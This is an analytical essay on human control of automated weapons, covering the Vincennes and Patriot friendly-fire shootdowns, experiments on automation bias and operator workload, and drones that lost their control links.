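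At 10:18 the airliner was 44 miles away and passing 2,500 feet. The ship challenged an Iranian P-3 patrol aircraft to the west, which replied that it was on a search mission and would keep clear. Officers worried about the P-3 because it was well placed to direct an attacker. At 10:19 the ship began calling the airliner on the military distress frequency, and about a minute later on the civilian one, but got no answer. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not monitoring the civilian distress frequency because he was busy with the climb and with two air traffic control centres.

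At 10:20 a shell jammed in one of the ship's guns. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other gun pointed at the boats, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information centre, where the crew ran the fight. In the same minute the identification supervisor saw a transponder code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, and he reported a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit. Another crew member typed "F-14" beside the aircraft's symbol on the large screens.

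At 10:21 the officer advising Rogers on the air threat told Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the regional commander, that an Iranian F-14 was approaching and that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. Less agreed but ordered a warning first. One officer, who had noticed the aircraft slowly climbing, jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning commercial air. Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard.

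The aircraft reached 20 miles at 10:22, and Rogers held his fire because the ship had detected no radar signal from it. Instead, he allowed the crew to point a missile-guidance radar at it. A fighter might carry equipment that detects this, but airliners normally do not. The next warning on the military frequency began "Iranian F-14", so an airline pilot would not have known it was meant for him.

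At 10:23 Aegis tracked the aircraft at 16 miles and 11,230 feet, still climbing. Once it came within 15 miles, a petty officer whose job was to relay information about air contacts reported that it was descending. He repeated this whenever there was a pause on the circuit, and near the end he was shouting. The officer beside Rogers passed the report on as fact.

At about 10:24 Rogers turned the firing key. Two missiles left the ship when the Airbus was 10 miles away at 12,950 feet, and hit it at 8 miles and 13,500 feet. All 290 people aboard died. Seven minutes and eight seconds had passed since the radar first detected the aircraft.

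### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

| | Aegis record | Crew's reports and recollections |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Rising throughout, 12,950 feet at launch | Descending; several recalled about 7,800 feet |
| Speed at launch | About 385 knots | About 445 knots |
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, and various Mode III codes |
| Type of aircraft | Not something Aegis could determine | F-14 |

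The recorded data appear to be sound. Analysts at the Navy's weapons centre rated them as good as any they had worked with, and witnesses on another frigate, the Sides, separately recalled a climbing aircraft with a code close or identical to 6760. Less is known about what the senior officers were looking at, because the display system did not save what they did at their consoles.

The false identification came from identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a ship sends a radio query and an aircraft's transponder replies with a code. Any aircraft can reply in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The identification supervisor read the replies on a separate indicator, which picked them up from a distance that he had to set by hand. He selected the airliner when it was near Bandar Abbas and didn't change the setting for almost 90 seconds. The airliner moved towards the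 ship, but the indicator was still picking up replies from near the airport. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the Mode II reply. Aegis never attached that reply to the airliner's track, but the supervisor attributed it to the airliner, a mistake that the indicator's design made easy.

The reported descent is harder to explain, because the petty officer's screen must have shown a steady climb. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist proposed "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts information that does not fit. The petty officer was sure that an F-14 was attacking. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation. The petty officer may have read out the range, which was falling, and others mistook it for the altitude, or he may have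 confused the two figures himself. The medical team arrived after the formal hearings had ended, and the evidence does not show which explanation is right.

Several men firmly remembered the aircraft being at 7,800 feet. It did pass through that altitude, but 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea. The mistakes then reached Washington. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had first described an aircraft at 7,000 to 9,000 feet and diving.

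The crew had reasons to expect an attacker. In the month before, American ships in the region had issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. But well over a thousand commercial flights crossed the area each week, and ships rarely had to challenge them, so crews could learn little from the challenges about how many airliners were in the sky. Nor could the crew tell an airliner from an F-14 by its speed, since an Airbus normally climbs at 350 to 370 knots and Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400.

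The ship's large screens showed the label "F-14", which a crew member had typed, but could not show the altitude that the radar was measuring. Officers had to read that from smaller displays. The officer beside Rogers had one directly in front of him but did not check it. He told the investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The large screens also drew the airway as a single line, although it was 20 miles wide. Flight 655 was well inside the airway, about 3 miles from its centre, but Rogers counted its distance from the line as a sign that it was not an airliner.

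Fogarty estimated that Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, much of which he spent on the gunboats. Rogers held fire while the aircraft closed from 20 miles to 10, which at its speed gave him roughly a minute and a half. During that time, Aegis recorded the aircraft climbing about 3,000 feet, but the people around him reported that it was diving. Extra time does little to help a commander if the reports he receives get worse.

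The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false report that the aircraft was descending mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought it may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because the aircraft could have attacked from 13,000 feet. He also argued that without the F-14 label the aircraft would have stayed "assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe is right, the most important decision was to treat an unidentified aircraft as an enemy until somebody proved otherwise. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his computer system.

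All three men were judging their own service or command, and they blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly into a battle. The captain of the Sides saw the same aircraft on his screens and judged it no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship, he had detected no radar signal from it, and he knew that F-14s had little ability to attack ships. However, he was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and not in the gunfight.

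### Did the crew trust the computer too much?

Singer says that the computer gave the airliner a symbol that made it look like an F-14, and that the crew trusted this over the hard data. But those data were also in the computer, and if the crew had relied on Aegis more, they would have known that the aircraft was climbing and that its track carried no military code. As Crowe pointed out, Aegis was never meant to identify an aircraft's type, and people had entered the F-14 label.

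Singer also says that none of the 18 people on the command team was willing to challenge the computer. One officer did challenge his colleagues by raising the possibility that the aircraft was an airliner. According to Singer, Aegis was in Semi-Automatic, the mode with the least autonomy, yet the crew had only a veto. The published investigation does not give the mode, but the firing sequence fits Semi-Automatic. The missile supervisor asked for confirmation of the order and pressed a button to authorise firing, and the captain turned a key. Firing therefore required the crew's consent, which they gave on false information.

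Singer's suspicion that the system's prestige contributed to the shootdown is better supported. He says the Navy trusted Aegis so much that the ship had authority to fire without asking a senior officer. In fact the ship did ask, but Less had no live data link to check what it told him, and the Department of Defense lists his confidence in Rogers and in Aegis among his reasons for agreeing. He may have mistaken a sailor's guess for a finding by the most advanced radar in the fleet. The people in the room with the screens could have made the same mistake, because a typed label doesn't show how little evidence supports it.

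Aegis might still have shot down the airliner without the crew's involvement. In an automatic mode set to engage any "assumed enemy" inside 20 miles, it would presumably have fired earlier than Rogers did.

### A Tornado returns to Kuwait

The Patriot is a ground-based missile system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its task was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles, and it had no assigned role against aircraft. But a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal as the Harpy does.

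The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British board of inquiry, describes how a Patriot battery destroyed a Tornado at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March (late on 22 March GMT). The jet was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, the Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading directly towards them. They sent an IFF query, got no response, and fired. The missile hit the aircraft at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and the navigator.

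Here the software did misidentify the target. It classified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the absence of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. A Tornado descending to land fitted these criteria. The board thought they should have been much tighter.

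A reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented the classification. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado's had a fault. The ground crew had checked it before the engines started, and the navigator had checked his switches in flight. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The crew could not use the procedures for flying home without IFF because they did not know it had failed.

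All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, which is unencrypted, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The board counted this as a contributing factor, though a transponder without power might not have replied in Mode 1 either.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, so they had a poor picture of the airspace. The Ministry of Defence describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that the soldiers were working on their own, not that the machine fired by itself. According to the summary, the crew decided to engage and launched the missile.

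The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, rather than the few seconds Singer mentions. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their exercises had covered generic threats, with little on Iraqi weapons or how to spot a false alarm. For a crew that believed the symbol, waiting meant letting a missile get closer to their radar.

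The soldiers kept to their rules of engagement throughout. When the summary came out, Ivor Caplin, a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the aircraft "in following its self-defence rules of engagement" (Caplin, 2004). The board criticised those rules as not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft from a wrong classification.

### The F/A-18 and the odds of a false alarm

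In April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (Arms Control Wonk, *Patriot Performance in Iraq*). The public account of this shootdown is much less detailed than the British account of the Tornado's. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, kept its full report classified and published a short summary without a timeline. According to the summary, the Patriot system identified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The Tornado was mistaken for the anti-radiation missile, so the F/A-18 must have been mistaken for the ballistic missile. The summary does not state how long the system misidentified White's aircraft or what the crew did to check the identification.

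In a third case, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, and the fighter bombed the battery's radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The pilot's side had taken the battery for an enemy one.

The Defense Science Board blamed poor IFF, weak links between the different air-defence systems, and the way the Army operated the Patriot. The operating protocol was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design. But in 30 days the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile.

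Two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, but the chance of error was much higher when an operator's screen showed a missile. Of the 11 targets, nine were ballistic missiles and two, or 18%, were friendly aircraft. A classifier can identify nearly every aircraft correctly and still raise many false alarms if nearly everything it sees is friendly. Training people to trust the symbol made sense for the war the Army had prepared for, in which most fast objects approaching a battery would have been hostile.

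Eight of the nine engagements were also successes, the ninth was a probable success, and no ballistic missile caused damage or loss of life. The board judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success overall. A battery that routinely waited for more information would have killed fewer friendly forces, but it might have let a missile through.

### Misread data and a wrong classification

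Singer treats the two disasters as much the same scenario, but their differences matter more for designing human control. The Vincennes's computer correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the officers believed their colleagues instead. The Patriot crew in Kuwait believed their computer, which was wrong. Telling operators to trust machines less would therefore have helped the Patriot crew but made the Vincennes's mistake more likely.

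The Vincennes crew also had a better chance of finding the mistake than the Patriot crew. An officer on the Vincennes needed only to look at the figures on his console. The Patriot crew had a symbol, a failed IFF query and a poor radio connection, and any independent check would have had to come over that connection. They formally gave their approval, but they had almost no basis for refusing except a general suspicion of the software, which their training had discouraged.

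Both crews took an aircraft's failure to reply as evidence that it was hostile. The airliner's pilot was probably too busy to hear the calls, and the Tornado's IFF had failed. An enemy would not have replied either, so the crews could not ignore the lack of a reply, but it is only as reliable a sign of an enemy as the equipment and procedures for replying.

Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* uses the Patriot to argue that automation can reduce human mistakes while introducing new kinds of error. The Vincennes case suggests a complication, because its crew made human mistakes while using an automated system. An awkward indicator led to the wrong code, and a screen that showed the label without the altitude helped the error spread.

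### What the inquiries recommended

Fogarty asked the Navy to reconsider the design of the large screens so they could show altitude, and to find a way for the IFF indicator to follow the aircraft an operator had selected. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Fogarty also proposed a study of stress in combat centres, and exercises in which some of the incoming drones would fly like airliners. On the Vincennes, he wanted a stronger officer coordinating air defence, and he wanted the captain's air-warfare adviser freed from talking on the radio. New warnings would give an aircraft's transponder code and position, so a pilot could tell the call was for him.

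The Secretary of Defense approved the findings in August 1988, as modified by the officers who reviewed them. Crist had rejected the new wording for warnings because he considered an existing revision adequate. The Aegis recommendations were for the chief of naval operations to reassess or investigate the equipment, which did not commit the Navy to changing it, and the Department of Defense file ends too early to show what he did. Nobody was punished. Crist had issued a letter of censure to the officer who passed on the false report of a descent, but the Secretary withdrew it on Crowe's recommendation.

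After the Tornado's loss, the British board made 12 recommendations, including research into how the aircraft's IFF could fail and closer coordination between route planners and airspace users. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft should exchange an IFF query and reply with a controller after take-off, and that the cockpit should warn the crew of any IFF failure. Either step might well have saved the two men. The Ministry of Defence wrote in May 2004 that work on the recommendations was under way.

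In the United States, the Defense Science Board called for repairs to Mode 4, safe return corridors for aircraft, better connections between systems, and more operator control over the Patriot's major actions. The added control would require new software, displays and training. Mode 4 had already performed poorly in many exercises, and the board said it remained "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. SpaceNews, reporting on the summary in 2005, wrote that the Pentagon still had to do more to limit the risk. CNA (2017) found that the American military had persistent trouble making advanced systems work together, and that this raised the risk of friendly fire.

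Some of the proposals need more of the operator's time than others. Questioning a classification takes up part of the minute he has to decide, and during a heavy attack he may have less than a minute. The Defense Science Board expected future wars to involve missiles and aircraft at once, which would put more pressure on operators while its own proposals gave them more to do. A working transponder, a return corridor and tighter software criteria can be put in place before a target appears. Similarly, CNA found that commanders in Afghanistan were more successful at protecting civilians when they moved critical tasks to an earlier stage of planning and left soldiers fewer decisions to make under pressure.

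## Experiments on people who supervise automated systems

Investigators of the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns could work out what the crews did, but they could not test whether a different display or a slower attack would have changed it. Experimenters can put many people through the same simulated task, change one condition at a time and count the mistakes. Their volunteers have often been students, though, and their mistakes did not kill anyone.

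A supervisor may miss something because his attention lapses after hours when nothing happens. He may have more decisions than he can get through. Or he may have enough time and attention but accept bad advice from a machine he trusts. A remedy for one problem can make another worse. For example, asking for approval at every step keeps a bored operator busy but adds to the work of one who is already overloaded.

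### Long watches

The evidence on lapses of attention is the thinnest. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses*, blame complacency partly on long stable periods with few critical decisions, and on monotony, fatigue and boredom. They suggest giving operators tasks that keep them alert and rehearsing rare emergencies in simulation. These ideas are plausible, but Cowen and Williams based them on their professional judgement as designers of control systems and did not test them.

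Short experiments cannot settle how boredom affects people who supervise automated systems. Cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point spent a median of 12 minutes on a 2025 experiment on AI advice, while Patriot crews in Iraq could wait days for a missile. Boredom is most likely to cause what psychologists call errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Errors of commission, by contrast, occur when a person acts on a machine's wrong advice. The cadets could change an answer only after receiving advice, so the experiment could not show whether they would have caught a problem unprompted.

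### Two drones instead of one

Singer's figure for overload is a 50% average drop in performance when an operator controls two drones instead of one, but he names no study for it. He quotes the NATO study in the next sentence for a separate point. He also doesn't explain what "performance" meant. If each drone did half as well, the two together would achieve only as much as one, and the second would be useless. If the operator's total score halved, adding the second drone would make the overall result worse.

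The experiment that best matches Singer's 50% figure may be one that Dixon, Wickens and Chang published in 2005. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) summarises it in a review of research on supervising several vehicles. Dixon's team tested whether one person could both navigate a small drone and run its sensors, work that took a crew of two on the Army's Shadow drone. One person could manage one drone without aids, and up to two with an autopilot or automatic alerts. The review gives no 50% figure for this experiment, so the connection is a guess, and Singer's number is weak evidence.

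### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Mary Cummings, an engineer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her colleagues compared studies by the largest number of vehicles that one person controlled effectively. In every study, the machine kept the vehicle in stable flight. The studies differed in whether the person or the machine handled the route and the mission, which includes choosing targets.

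| Simulated vehicles | Route | Mission decisions | Most vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drones, no aids | Person | Person | 1 |
| Small drones with autopilot | Consent | Person | 2 |
| Small drones with automatic alerts | Person | Consent | 2 |
| Drones in Ruff's experiments | Consent or veto | Consent | 4 |
| Dunlap's combat drones | Consent | Consent | 4 |
| Cummings's combat drones | Consent | Person picks from a few options, or consent | 5 |
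| Munitions that search a wide area | Machine | Consent or veto | 8 |
| Tomahawk missiles | Machine | Consent | 12 |

Cummings and colleagues conclude that people can control more vehicles as automation increases. By their account, the number levels off at four or five while the machine still needs human consent, and rises to between 8 and 12 only when it can make navigation or mission decisions without approval. But the Tomahawk operators still had to approve mission decisions, and they could handle 12 missiles because the missiles flew and navigated entirely on their own. Automating everything except the choice of target may therefore let one person supervise many weapons and stay in the loop, as long as the choices do not all arrive together.

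The numbers are rough. The reviewers assigned the levels of automation afterwards, to studies designed for other purposes. The studies had no common score, and expert observers generally judged whether operators controlled the vehicles well enough. Nearly all the studies used identical vehicles, whereas a real operator might have several types and a team to talk to.

The number of vehicles matters less than how much work they create for the operator. In the combat-drone experiments, operators performed well when the workload was low, whatever help the computer gave them, but worse when it was high. For attacks on enemy air defences, Cummings's group estimated a limit of about five drones per operator. In a model that counted fuel, missed targets and delays, the best number was between two and four.

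A simple calculation shows why the limit is so low. Suppose each drone can look after itself for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of the operator's attention. Each drone's cycle lasts 75 seconds, so the operator can serve five:

number of drones = (time alone + attention needed) / attention needed = 75 / 15 = 5

This assumes he always knows which drone needs him and what it was doing. If he spends another 15 seconds working that out at each visit, a visit takes 30 seconds and he can serve only 90 / 30 = 3 drones. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) found that including delays of this general kind cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. An operator who does not have to approve each action still needs time to understand it, and losing track of the situation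 cut the prediction by 36% even with a highly automated system that needed only a veto.

*Effectiveness of Human-Autonomy Teams in UAV Operations* reports that five of six operators at the Naval Postgraduate School violated airspace limits when they managed more than one ScanEagle surveillance drone. The operators also misdiagnosed some errors, missed others, and said it was hard to avoid tunnel vision while dealing with a problem. Six people are too few for a reliable rate, but the waiting-time model predicts failures of this kind.

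Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a field project for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which teams sent swarms of up to 250 aerial drones and ground rovers through military urban training sites to gather information. One person can supervise 100 vehicles if they mostly direct the swarm as a whole, but they could not study 100 separate targets in the same way. One of the researchers called the work a first step towards such a system.

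### Consent and veto compared

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper published the best-known direct comparison in 2002. Their volunteers supervised simulated drones under manual control, consent or veto. Cummings and colleagues report that, in this experiment and a 2004 follow-up, operators with up to four drones scored best on performance, understood the situation best and trusted the system most under consent, which required them to approve each action. When the automation was less reliable, trust and performance fell, especially with more drones.

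This is good evidence for keeping people in the loop when they have few machines and enough time. It doesn't show that requiring consent would still work better with 20 drones, since each approval takes time and a busier operator has more approvals to give. Cummings's own experiments found that performance under consent could drop sharply as the workload rose. When several drones had to schedule and carry out their tasks, a system that went ahead unless the operator vetoed it could improve performance.

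However, the same research found that operators with only a veto were more likely to accept the machine's plan without checking it. Cummings and colleagues consider a veto suitable for shutting down a nuclear reactor close to an accident, but dangerous in the uncertain conditions of military command. A reactor's designers can define the emergency in advance, and an unnecessary shutdown is usually recoverable. In combat, a shot cannot be taken back, and the enemy tries to create situations that the designers did not expect.

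Researchers cite the Patriot missile system, whose crews had about 15 seconds to veto the computer, as an operational example of automation bias. But according to the British inquiry into the loss of a Tornado jet to a Patriot missile, the crew had about a minute and launched the missile themselves, so that case does not fit the veto model neatly.

### Choosing a missile for a new target

The US Navy faced the question of trust with a new version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight. The Navy foresaw strikes of as many as 128 missiles. If an enemy launcher revealed itself by transmitting, an operator would have to decide which missile to divert.

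Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, split the choice of which missile to send to a target into parts. A computer should find the missiles with enough fuel and the right warhead, since searching through 128 of them would overwhelm a person. Choosing the best of the remaining candidates is harder to automate because the operator may have information the computer lacks. For instance, the operator may have intelligence that another target is expected soon, which makes it unwise to use a particular missile now.

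Cummings and Guerlain tested the second part on 64 engineering students at the University of Virginia, who each had about 90 minutes of training and passed a quiz on the symbols. The students worked from printed displays. One version showed a table of data about the missiles, and the other added icons marking the computer's suggested solutions. The researchers compared how quickly and correctly the students chose. They found that more automation did not necessarily improve performance, and saw signs that people could follow the suggestions out of automation bias. They therefore kept automation of the retargeting decision to a minimum.

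The students were not keeping a long watch or managing 12 missiles, so boredom and overload are not needed to explain why advice failed to help them. However, the experiment used a printed sheet, and naval officers at a missile console may respond differently.

People can become less careful about checking a system's advice when it has usually been good. In Dunlap's experiments with combat drones, operators became used to accepting proposals that were usually correct, and under higher levels of automation they destroyed more objects that were not targets. In a 2016 review, Lyell and Coiera found the same pattern more widely. People made more automation bias errors when a system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Making a targeting computer more reliable will reduce the number of wrong suggestions, but the operator may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

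### Knowledge of AI in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave an aircraft-identification task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, to test whether knowing more about AI reduces automation bias. A journal published the study in 2024.

Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and the time limit was 7 or 10 seconds. In most of these rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was described as "still undergoing testing" or as having been through "extensive testing and training", and whether the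 advice was right.

People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with somewhat more background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their view, complete novices are wary of AI, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know it well rely on it about as much as they should.

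The curve measures how often people switched, and switching was often sensible because participants could barely do the task. They got an average of 2.65 of the 5 practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5. The top of the curve for factual knowledge of AI is also based on only 25 participants, those who answered both quiz questions correctly. The experiment is better evidence that reliance changes with knowledge than that the most knowledgeable people rely on AI correctly.

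### West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. This time they analysed good and bad advice separately, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves.

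The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the rounds with an AI adviser, compared with 9.0% for the public. But the advice was wrong in only about half of the rounds with an adviser. Counting only the rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and views and knowledge of AI, the researchers estimated that the cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The cadets made these errors even though the exercise was short and they could check the answer.

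Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, though they accept that they have not proved it. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right against 52% for the public. The difference remained after the adjustment for practice scores, which supports their explanation. But fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and the public had answered three years earlier, in 2022, before chatbots became common. The researchers argue that this delay does not matter because identifying a drawing of an aircraft takes no technical knowledge, but people's readiness to accept a computer's advice may still have changed in that time.

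They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and they attribute this to algorithm aversion, an unjustified reluctance to use an algorithm's advice. That figure is probably far too high. If the advice was correct in half of the cadets' 516 rounds, their 229 "rejections" would make up nearly nine-tenths of those correct-advice rounds. Many must have come from cadets whose first answer already agreed with the advice, so they had no reason to change it.

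The cadets changed their minds in 8.5% of cases when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that it was still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust. But both advisers were wrong equally often in the experiment, so the label alone made the cadets more willing to change their minds. In service, they would have to depend on the people who tested the system to label it honestly.

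### Which remedies helped

Relieving the operator of routine work has the best experimental support. In Dixon's study, auditory alerts improved only the tasks they concerned, while automating a task such as navigation also improved the operator's other work. Researchers have also tested systems that track the operator's eyes. One predicted when the operator was about to miss a hazard and gave a warning, which halved the damage to simulated drones. A control station with several gaze-based aids had a smaller effect, raising the mission completion rate from 95.4% to 97.3% among 30 volunteers.

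Automation does not remove the limit on human attention. Dixon and Wickens found that performance fell as the workload grew, even when the automation was perfectly reliable.

There is less evidence on how to reduce undue trust. The West Point results suggest that training may help, but the experiment did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, draws on a comparison of Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. It recommends standards for how well users must understand a system before they operate it.

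Cowen and Williams propose that the operator see each step of the machine's reasoning and question it before consenting. This would probably make the operator think harder, and would certainly take longer. They make an exception when there is almost no time to respond, which is when militaries most want to drop the requirement for consent. The aircraft experiments gave people at least 7 seconds to identify a single aircraft, far more than an operator would have for each missile in a large, fast attack.

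## Drones that lost their control link

Even a rested, well-trained and attentive operator cannot control a drone that his orders do not reach. Such losses of contact are routine and seldom serious, according to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010). The aircraft normally circles until its operators reconnect. But in three well-publicised US cases between 2009 and 2011, an aircraft did something its operators had not planned.

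### Flying by satellite

American crews have flown two armed drones, the MQ-1 Predator and the larger MQ-9 Reaper, from cockpits on the ground. A pilot flies the aircraft while a second crew member runs the cameras and weapons. The cockpit connects to the aircraft by direct radio, which needs a clear line of sight, or by satellite when the aircraft is over the horizon, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a missing Predator.

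Communications satellites that stay above one point on the equator orbit at about 36,000 kilometres. Radio travels at 300,000 kilometres per second, so a signal takes this long to go up to the satellite and down again:

2 × 36,000 / 300,000 = 0.24 seconds

The video takes at least 0.24 seconds to reach the pilot, and his command takes another 0.24 seconds to reach the aircraft. Any correction therefore arrives about half a second late, plus the pilot's reaction time. Compressing the video, encrypting it and passing it through ground stations add further delay.

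A half-second delay hardly matters at cruising height, but near the runway, a gust that pushes the aircraft down at 2 metres per second lowers it by a metre before any correction can arrive. A pilot who responds to the delayed picture may then overcorrect. A direct radio signal travels 100 kilometres in less than a thousandth of a second. The Air Force therefore stationed crews at the airfields to handle take-off and landing, while crews elsewhere flew the rest of the mission.

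Every Reaper take-off and landing needed such a local crew until a test in July 2021, Air Combat Command (2021) reported. A crew in Nevada flew a Reaper over a satellite link to Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico, where it landed and took off again without a local crew flying it. The base kept a direct radio link ready for emergencies, according to Sanchez in *Untethered MQ-9 from Creech lands at Holloman*. The satellite signal was no faster than before, but an autopilot aboard the aircraft now made the quick corrections. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite* adds that the system still requires a human crew to keep the flight safe.

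Satellites in lower orbits shorten the delay. A signal takes less than a hundredth of a second to travel to a satellite 1,000 kilometres up and back. In *Capability Provides Global Coverage That Enables Operations Anywhere in the World*, Reaper manufacturer General Atomics reports significantly less delay in early tests of a low-orbit link.

### Telling jamming from a fault

When the link is delayed, the operator can still control the drone, but more slowly. Jamming overwhelms the radio signal with noise, so the operator loses control. The drone may still be able to determine its position and follow instructions stored on board.

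Spoofing, or sending false navigation signals, can make a drone arrive in the wrong place even if it follows its stored route perfectly. A GPS receiver works out its position from weak satellite signals, and a stronger imitation can make it calculate the wrong position. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer* cites a 2003 study from Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, on how to do this. The attacker first sends signals that match the target's true position, then gradually shifts them.

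Equipment can also fail without enemy action, and the operator sees the same blank screen whether the radio is broken or jammed. When a Predator crashed in September 2012 shortly after losing its satellite link, the head of the investigation thought a power failure might have come first, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine (2013). If so, the same fault cut the link and brought down the aircraft. A link can also fail in only one direction. In May 2009 a Predator lost the channel that carried data back to its operators, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009). The aircraft never returned to base, and nobody found a crash site.

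The cause of a lost link is sometimes never found. On 4 September 2017, a new crew took over a Predator about 16 hours into its mission and within a minute lost both the video and the ability to send commands. The aircraft was flying normally at 13,000 feet. It should have followed an emergency route that the pilot had entered, but neither radar controllers nor a nearby fighter could find it there with any certainty. Analysts who examined the cockpit's data logs could not explain the loss, and the U.S. Air Force never recovered the wreck.

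### The Reaper over Afghanistan

On 13 September 2009 a crew lost control of a Reaper drone on a combat mission over Afghanistan. The drone stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country, so a crewed Air Force aircraft brought it down in the remote north, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*. The drone hit a mountainside, and the Air Force had no reports of civilian casualties.

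Military documents that WikiLeaks published the next year gave a fuller account. According to the summary in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), the armed Reaper was heading for Tajikistan and its controllers had repeatedly tried to reconnect. An F-15E fighter took off from Bagram Airfield and knocked out the Reaper's engine with a missile. The drone's operator then regained control at the last minute and steered it into the mountain.

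The original announcement did not explain why the link failed or why the Reaper kept flying. The Register reports that the drone did not follow its safety procedures, which could mean that the lost-link routine never started or that it started with a bad route. Either way, people could stop the drone only by sending another aircraft after it. That worked because the Americans controlled the airspace and had only one stray drone to catch. They could not have counted on it over enemy territory, or with dozens of drones out of contact at once.

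### The Fire Scout near Washington

The MQ-8B Fire Scout is an uncrewed helicopter that the US Navy was testing for reconnaissance. On 2 August 2010, operators at Patuxent River, Maryland, lost contact with one about 75 minutes after take-off (FlightGlobal, 2010). It should have returned to base, but it flew about 23 miles (37 kilometres) north-north-west at 2,000 feet and entered the restricted airspace around Washington.

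According to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*, the Navy's spokesman said the unmanned helicopter was about 40 miles from the capital and that contact was lost for about 20 minutes. During that time, its transponder sent the code for lost communications, and the Navy told the civilian air authorities that the aircraft was its own. The operators switched to a second ground station, reconnected and landed the helicopter safely. AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* says no conflicts with other aircraft were reported.

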